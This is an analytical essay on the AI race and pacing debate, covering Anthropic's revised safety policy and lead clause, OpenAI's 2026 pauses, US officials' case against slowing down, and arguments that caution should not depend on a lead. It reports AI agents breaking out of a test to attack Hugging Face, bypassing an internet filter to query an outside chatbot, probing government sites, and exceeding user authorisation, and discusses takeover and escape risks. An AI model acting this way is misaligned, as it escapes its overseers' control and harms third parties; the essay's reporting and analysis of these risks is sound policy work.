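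Karnofsky's main complaint about the old version is that it demanded the impossible. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would require defences against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build those in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions almost as burdensome, and he thought either would be the wrong choice for one company acting alone. The rule also distorted the company's judgement, because employees had a strong reason to find that a threshold hadn't been crossed if crossing it would stop the business. Williams and Freund accept that this was a real problem.

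Karnofsky thinks some companies just behind the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore thinks it is too generous to them to compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do, because in that situation both sides would gain if both held back, though each is tempted to go ahead. He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. A company that stopped alone and fell behind would seem to want everyone else to stop because it was losing.

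The second point is a reason to be ahead when asking for a slowdown. It doesn't settle when the leader should ask, and a leader can always expect to be in a stronger position later.

Karnofsky sees Appendix A as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and expects it to do little good or harm. Anthropic knows too little about its competitors' safeguards and unreleased models to promise more. He can imagine circumstances in which a company should pause alone, but he doubts that anyone could describe them precisely enough in advance to turn them into a rule.

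Critics object that promises a company can rewrite are not real promises. Karnofsky answers that revising the RSP was long and hard, and he had been pushing for it since February 2025. This shows that the RSP was somewhat hard to change, but the revision took about a year, and by Anthropic's own account the company made the change before it reached the levels at which the old promise would have been hardest to keep.

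### The assessment from GovAI

Williams and Freund, who do not write on GovAI's behalf, disliked the change at first. They thought a public promise to pause gave a company more to lose by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was real, and might have pushed others to act. They worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on the RSP, would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

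They came to support dropping the promise because they thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise on paper but used the exception, which would have given it a reason to claim that its own models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

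They still think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic also largely evaluates its own work. If the real obstacle is that no company can stop alone, they write, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation than it has.

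Their more favourable verdict rests mostly on the new risk reports and public safety goals, which would be just as useful without the lead clause. They say much less about whether Anthropic could ever meet the clause's conditions.

### A close race in September 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. If both companies had been about to cross Anthropic's threshold for highly capable models, Appendix A would not have required Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic would not have counted as "in the lead", because it could not have had clear evidence that OpenAI would fail to follow it soon. It also could not have had strong evidence that every competitor had catastrophic risk under control, since OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face only weeks before.

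OpenAI was in the same position under its charter. No rival was clearly about to reach AGI first, so the company did not have to stop competing with anyone.

Yet Amodei published his first call for pacing that month. By his own account of the danger, a slowdown became urgent at a time when his company's policy did not require one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did pause some of its work. On August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On August 18, it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28, according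 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for hacking. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, restricting the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. These steps fit the company's Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical system until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, whether or not it is ahead of competitors.

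OpenAI began a broader pause in response to a new incident on September 20, in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

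On September 28, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

In these accounts, OpenAI's reasons for slowing down are dangerous capabilities, failed containment and a model that exceeded its instructions. It never cites a lead, and it didn't have a comfortable one. On September 22, two days after the chatbot incident, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

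OpenAI's pauses show that a company can delay its work without being ahead, which counts against the idea that only a leader can. But OpenAI was responding to things that had already gone wrong, one of which had harmed another company, and almost any business would stop a product that had done this. The lead clause covers the harder case of a developer that expects a danger nobody has yet seen, and OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about that. The August pauses were also short. Astra was on its way to customers within a month of the announcement that it might be Critical.

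In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would again depend on what a system can do, not on who builds it first.

### Anthropic's delay and its own clause

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model, announced on the same day, did not follow from the lead clause either. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He mentioned rivals only to show what the company stood to lose by delaying, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that believes this can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay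 falls under the sentence Anthropic added in April about holding back in other circumstances.

UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 others are following. The company trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. But its smaller research projects continue, which offsets part of the delay, as Amodei acknowledges. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has kept updating its existing top models in recent months.

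Anthropic may also be near the threshold at which its lead clause would start to matter. METR examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic's definition of highly capable models also involves a doubling, but it counts capabilities in general and uses a different baseline. It compares the current speed with the fastest sustained progress, over at least three generations of models, from before AI contributed much to the research.

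On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its RSP. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic now meets the first condition for being "in the lead". Whether it must delay would then depend on how far ahead it is of its nearest competitor.

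Amodei did make one promise that month without mentioning competitors. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This goes further than anything in Appendix A, but he made the promise in an essay, and he and his colleagues would decide whether its condition had been met.

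## The case that no lead is large enough to slow down

Amodei would let the US slow down by no more than its lead over China, but senior figures in the American government oppose slowing down at all. On September 13, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he accepted that the government could set some guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen.

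Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away". He also said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

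Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, said in June that America's "biggest risk" in the field was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and added that the large American defence budget would not protect the country, according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

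David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former "AI czar", estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours.

None of the four sets out a full argument in these remarks, but together they suggest one. Its premises are that winning the race is decisive, a small lead could become permanent, nobody can be sure how large the lead is, China would not slow down in return, and delay reduces growth.

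### What winning would mean

Trump doesn't say what the winner would gain. Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast on China, describes the American hawks' view as an outsider in The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck*. He says that by winning they usually mean building AI that can improve itself, which would progress too fast for the other country to keep up. They fear that China would use such a system to attack American infrastructure and build superweapons.

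Each month of a lead matters more if AI will speed up research. Suppose the US is seven months ahead, and AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level. By the time China reaches that level, seven months after the US, the US has made 14 months' worth of progress at the old speed, so the capability gap has doubled. If the US had given up four months of its lead beforehand, the gap would be only six months' worth. Each month given up before the speedup reduces the later gap by two months' worth of progress, and with a tenfold speedup it would reduce it by ten.

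But the lead in months has not grown. China now works at double speed too, so it needs seven months to reach the level the US has just reached. The lead would become permanent only if something else happened, such as the US using its temporary superiority to disable Chinese data centres, or getting a bigger speedup from its larger stock of chips. The hawks could well be right that one of these would happen, but self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee it.

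Bessent's argument also depends on who wins. He told a House committee on September 15 that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology, and that keeping advanced chips away from other countries is very important, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. But in January the government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although Beijing told its companies to hold off. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks himself pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he worked at the White House. Defenders argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the sales are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a few months will decide the race.

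### Why uncertainty favours speed

Estimates of the lead differ widely because labs keep their strongest models to themselves for months and public tests capture only some of what a system can do. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%.

For someone who thinks winning the AI race would give a decisive advantage, uncertainty about the size of the lead is a reason to go faster. If the US overestimates its lead and slows down, it could lose for good. If it underestimates its lead and keeps racing, it only gives up some caution that it had time for, so racing unnecessarily looks like the smaller mistake.

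The claim that no lead is large enough to slow down is true only if sprinting is fairly safe. If a Chinese victory and a loss of human control would be equally bad, delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of losing control by more percentage points than it adds to the chance of a Chinese victory. With the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a careful slowdown cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, so it would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a Chinese victory by 30 points. Trump, who says the dangers won't happen, would put the benefit near zero, so on his view a larger lead gives no more reason to slow down.

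Johnson accepts that AI could run away, so he can't dismiss the comparison so easily. His remarks don't show how much danger he would accept to stay ahead. Much of the disagreement about the lead is really about how dangerous AI is.

### Whether China would slow down too

The US would risk less by slowing down if China did the same. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hopes Chinese developers will reach the same conclusion, leading to some form of "mutual slowing." The officials who oppose a slowdown assume this won't happen.

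Those who argue that no lead is large enough to slow down have some evidence. Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal, as Washington did, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count reported by NDTV. Major American labs launched or updated at least 10 to 12 in the same month. These counts are a poor measure of the pace of research because they include minor variants, but neither side was visibly holding back.

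People in China make the same assumption about Americans. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Global Times that no company would really slow down and that each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. He keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build the same models without him. He also thinks it would be disastrous for Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which is Bessent's argument about good guys and bad guys with the sides reversed.

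China's refusal is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei asked democracies to slow down while keeping their lead as large as possible, partly by tightening controls on China. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. A government could reject Amodei's plan and still consider one that treated both sides alike.

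The US has not pressed for such a plan. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI. Bessent described it in November as a way to share methods for testing models before release and to communicate about serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As long as neither government offers to slow down, each can cite the lack of an offer as proof that the other wouldn't.

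### The cost to growth

Trump expects AI to produce "unbelievable growth", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Spending on data centres has already sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. In late August Trump warned that public opposition to data centres was an economic threat and might give China the upper hand. Bessent says the administration wants "the optimal growth rate", which it hopes to reach by dealing with innovation and security together. Growth is thus both a benefit in itself and a way to win the race.

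Many voters disagree. In a Marist poll, 65% of registered voters opposed data centres in their area, and in a Quinnipiac poll more than seven in ten preferred candidates who back stricter rules on AI.

The economic argument is stronger against slowing deployment than against slowing development. If a government capped only the computing power that labs use for research, companies could keep selling their existing models and might even have more chips to run them on. The economy would lose whatever better models would have added during the delay, and investors might spend less on data centres if they expected slower progress. But these losses would be far smaller than those from giving up AI's current uses.

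Bessent's alternative to a slowdown is legal liability. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told the House committee nothing would guarantee safety better than making the labs "liable for what they build". He accused the labs of offering to slow down in return for a waiver. He also warned that the large labs might capture their regulators and stifle competition, and he wanted more open American models to compete with Chinese ones.

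Amodei had asked for something narrower than Bessent implied, a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. OpenAI, however, had supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm that AI causes. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to prevent harms that it could afford to pay for, but less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company or leave nobody able to sue.

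When AI labs called for regulation, Sacks replied that if they wanted to avoid building superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to. This is a fair challenge to executives who complain about a pace they set themselves. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its domestic rivals, and an agreement among several might need the legal permission that Amodei requested. Sacks's advice also conflicts with his claim that every month counts, since a voluntary slowdown would use up as much of the American lead as a compulsory one.

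### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of controls for each company:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These should cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
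2. An internal team to check that the controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The document leaves open the possibility that the government will later make these steps law.

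Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force. Its signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The official writes that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. A later sentence in the accord is firmer, describing the companies as "committed to doing this", but it gives no deadline. The official also finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that President Joe Biden's administration obtained in 2023.

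The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes. It also leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that companies could therefore decide for themselves what counts as safety.

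The accord also doesn't limit speed. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that the accord never mentions pacing, which several of the companies had been advocating two weeks earlier. A company could comply with all four layers and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. It might lose some time if an auditor found a serious problem, but the text gives auditors no power to stop a training run.

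The accord moves the administration some way towards Amodei's first step, outside evaluation. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump's officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. But the accord leaves out Amodei's second step, a shared limit on progress. At the UN a week earlier, Trump had rejected rules imposed in advance, while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global standards. *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) describes the accord as putting Trump's position into practice. Amodei signed it as a way "to win safely", though he said how to deal with the risks was still under discussion.

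### Qian's reply

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, questions the fear behind these arguments. She found no one in Washington who could tell her how far ahead was far enough. She doubts that better measurements alone would help, because people keep saying that China is catching up even though existing tests consistently put it behind. She thinks they are really asking how far ahead the US *should* be, and answering by looking at Chinese strengths that seem threatening.

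She calls these claims the "but China" bundle. Three concern the talent, electricity and data that go into AI. The others concern what comes out of it: commercial success, the use of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and the spread of AI through the economy. She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for usable capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

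China trains many engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from the US, including Moonshot's chief executive. Qian responds that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, have fewer chips for experiments, and are much smaller. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

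Her figure covers only people who had already moved to the US, not graduates who never left China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top researchers are staying there to work. Qian's broader point still holds, because where graduates settle takes years to change and a pacing period would probably be shorter.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it can't replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks, so a US slowdown wouldn't let China turn its spare power into a lead. This argument holds up well for a delay of a year or so. It is less convincing for the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would give Chinese chipmakers much longer to catch up.

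**Data.** Labs in the US and China do their initial training on much the same mostly Western internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Some people think surveillance and state control of the internet give China more training material, but Chinese platforms keep their data from one another. Later stages of training also need specialised material, which Chinese labs still buy and which raw surveillance data can't easily replace. Qian cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that these stages' share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

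In September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from the answers of American models. China gets this advantage by following the US, and faster American progress would give it better models to copy.

**Adoption.** The argument is that China is better at everything except the frontier, so the US must not lose its one advantage. Qian regards commercial use and diffusion as largely separate from frontier progress. The evidence on which country leads in them is mixed. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face have a Chinese model as their base, according to Trivium. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, by 80,000 Hours' account, and ByteDance's chatbot has fewer than half as many monthly users as ChatGPT has weekly users. Chinese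 companies therefore do well at getting developers to build on their models, but much less well at making money from them.

### What her reply leaves standing

Qian's reply is most effective against the claim that uncertainty favours speed. She gives good reasons to doubt that talent, power or data could produce a sudden Chinese leap while the US slowed down. She can't rule out a secret breakthrough or the theft of a model. But her reply means that an official who wants to race in case China is secretly ahead has to name a more plausible source for that advantage.

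Her arguments do little to show that China would slow down in return, and suggest only that the US could wait for a while even if China didn't. She also says little about the claim that delay reduces growth, except where people present Chinese adoption as a reason to keep racing at the frontier.

The claim that winning the AI race would be decisive holds up almost entirely. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory, "the larger, the better" is a reasonable answer to Qian's question rather than a symptom of anxiety. Every extra month of lead makes defeat a little less likely, so the US should not relax at any lead. Qian could reply that this argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead, and that someone who would refuse to slow down with a lead of six months, two years or ten years should stop citing China's progress as the reason.

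The record so far is weak evidence against a decisive prize. Chinese labs have kept producing models that match American ones from about half a year earlier, and neither side has gained a permanent advantage. Hawks can answer that self-improving AI will break this pattern, and that a leader could keep its best models private so that nobody could copy their answers. Nobody has tested either claim, since no country has had a large lead in self-improving AI.

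Trump's version also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built. According to the Associated Press, he argued that winning would itself help address the risks. That might be true of risks from a hostile China or from criminals using weaker systems, but winning would not help if the winning US system itself escaped control.

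## The case that caution should not depend on who is ahead

Amodei and Trump disagree about slowing down, but both base their arguments on the American lead. Other writers think a developer of dangerous AI should take the same care whether it is ahead, tied or behind. They doubt that being overtaken would be worse than continuing at full speed. Some argue that trying to get ahead creates much of the danger. Others say there is no race to win, or that they would fear the winner even if it were their own country.

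### Why racing for a lead may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the hawks their main assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. For the advantage to be decisive, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. A government about to lose that protection would have good reason to sabotage or attack its rival's project before it succeeded. In their view, the US could avoid a serious risk of war only in one of three situations:

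- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. In that case it isn't racing, and the US has no need to race either.
- The US hides the project. This is unlikely to work, because the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal.
- China thinks it can still win. The race must then be close, which leaves neither side time to spare for safety.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a lead and then use it to slow down, because a lead long enough for that is also long enough to alarm the rival. A lead as long as the one Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would give China much less reason to believe it could catch up. Katzke and Futerman find a similar problem with espionage. If China can steal American models, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to use force.

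They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but argue that the hawks' assumptions make it more likely and more harmful. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped. It would probably also have to improve very quickly to outpace every rival's AI, leaving its makers little time to develop ways of controlling it.

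The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a race weakens safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of this research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, and these are of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. Even a perfect solution to alignment would leave other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to obedient AI systems. Dealing with those takes laws, treaties and public debate, which don't speed up just because AI development does.

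In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply these worries to Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead. For the plan to work, the US would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either frighten Beijing into accepting a safety regime or disarm China without unacceptable harm. The US would also have to care about safety by then, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

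They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Governments tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. This weakens the argument from war. It also weakens the case for racing, because a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence isn't racing to build it.

All of these arguments concern *seeking* a lead. A developer that is already six months ahead threatens no one by slowing down. The arguments therefore count heavily against Aschenbrenner's advice to get two years ahead first, but hardly at all against using an existing lead to slow down. Amodei's plan falls in between. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country bent on racing has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Amodei rejects the first but keeps the second.

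### If the rival races anyway

The usual reply is that a party that slows down alone may hand control to one that is less careful. Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical example that supports this. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the US holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which it would regard as a disaster whatever the outcome. A US government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. Restraint becomes the better choice only if it influences China enough to cut the chance that China goes ahead to less than 10%.

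Hawks tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Katzke and Futerman see a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from the first dilemma to the second in steps, giving each outcome a score. The last column shows how confident a government would have to be that its rival was holding back before it did better by holding back too.

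| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hawks' view, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| The same, with the dangers of a race counted in full | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| The same, with doubts that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| The same, with the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
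| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

In the fourth row, for example, a government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *p* has an expected score of 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, which are equal when *p* is one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, so readers should not treat one third as an estimate.

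Once the dangers of a race are counted, the outcome is worse for everyone, but each government still does better by racing. Restraint becomes a sensible bet only when they also assign a higher value to holding back together, because they think cooperation would make both AI and war less dangerous. Their case against racing therefore needs a workable agreement, and they accept that a race may be hard to avoid without one. They take no position on what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that a government that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

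One version of the argument doesn't need trust. If human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, a race between both sides could be worse than holding back alone. A government should then be careful even if its opponent isn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton took this view of the first atomic test, and would rather have accepted Nazi rule than run any chance that the bomb would vaporise the atmosphere.

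Compton's comparison is harder to apply to AI. The atmosphere is safe if nobody ignites it, but if one side stops racing to build AI, its rival can still lose control of what it builds. One side holding back prevents a catastrophe only if a second racer would make one considerably more likely. A second racer might, since a rival with nobody close behind could take more time, but a rival that didn't believe in the danger might not slow down.

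### Whether there is a race to win

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI has no decisive prize. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but AI has no such endpoint. Countries will keep adding capabilities, and whoever is ahead in one year may be behind in the next. Arbel and Tokson think a country could win for good only by conquering its competitor, destroying the competitor's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation, and that officials who have this in mind should say so.

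Arbel and Tokson also argue that speeding up often helps the laggard. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies distilled its models using more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

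On this view, an American lead in AI is worth having for the same reasons as a lead in any other global industry. Governments weigh such leads against safety when they regulate medicines or cars, and on this view they should do the same for AI.

Some technological leads last, and Arbel and Tokson name two that have held for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They argue that those leads rest on factories and hands-on skill, while AI research spreads through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. But the American lead in compute rests on chips, which come from the kind of industry they say is hard to copy. By their distinction, the US could keep that lead even if its lead in research kept shrinking. They seem to accept this, since they recommend that policymakers who want a lasting lead invest in chips, data centres and power.

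Self-improving AI is a harder case for Arbel and Tokson. They expect diminishing returns, so a laggard would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. If returns didn't diminish, the leader could pull away. Even a temporary lead could have lasting effects if the leader used it to cripple its rival. Arbel and Tokson therefore give good reasons to treat a lead as one consideration among several, but not to ignore it.

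Their argument is also mostly about countries. American companies compete for customers and staff, and would keep doing so even if people in Washington stopped talking about China.

### What talk of a race does

Belief in an AI race may have effects even if no race exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that the narrative of a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. Arbel and Tokson quote a recent example from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

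Ó hÉigeartaigh has since examined the claim that China is racing to superintelligence and concluded, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported it. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which gain from light regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many strong models were free to download.

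Scott Alexander, who accepts much of the race framework, describes Chinese strategy similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He writes that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. In the meantime, it accepts being one or two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner.

This evidence has limits. A secret programme wouldn't appear in public statements, and attitudes may be changing. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own skills within a year, does not treat it as ordinary software. The writers who fear that American talk will start a race offer no proof that it has changed Chinese policy so far. Their claim is a prediction, though it rests on the familiar pattern in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for threats.

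### How Beijing responded to the pacing proposals

On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the calls for a slowdown. According to Qi, Guo called for "open and inclusive" development of AI and said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance and benefit nobody. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing also said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook", but doesn't name the official.

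Commentators in the state press are more specific than Guo, whose quoted remarks don't mention chips. They accuse American companies of wanting to slow down at home while tightening controls on China in order to stay on top. Qi's article in Global Times presents Amodei and the officials who reject a moratorium as part of the same effort to contain China. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told the paper that the companies' warnings were a face-saving excuse, because their huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume that others will do to them what they would do to others.

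The accusation is partly right about Amodei's plan, since he does want tighter chip controls to protect the American lead during a slowdown. But that doesn't show that the safety concerns are a pretext. Anthropic later postponed its own next model, which gave its American competitors an opening and did nothing to hold back China. Beijing would also object to chip controls whether or not AI was dangerous, so its objection is little evidence either way.

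China has no obvious reason to join a plan that it expects to leave it further behind. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment with everyone, a form of caution that avoids this problem. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, methods for getting a model to follow instructions can also make it more useful, so sharing them could reduce the leader's advantage.

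### A lead over everyone at home

Hawks worry about which country would win. Katzke and Futerman also ask who inside the winning country would control the AI system. A system that could defeat a nuclear superpower could also defeat the rest of its own country. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security services, would have the same advantage over American citizens that hawks want the US to have over China, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

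Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, which gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate. An AI force would refuse only if its builders had made it obey constitutional principles ahead of its operators. Katzke and Futerman think that designing such a system takes political philosophy and institutional design as well as engineering, and that a fast, secret project would leave little room for either. They agree with the hawks that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if the US remained a democracy, but they doubt that it would. Rendall and colleagues likewise respond to Aschenbrenner, who feared permanent totalitarian rule from abroad, that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home.

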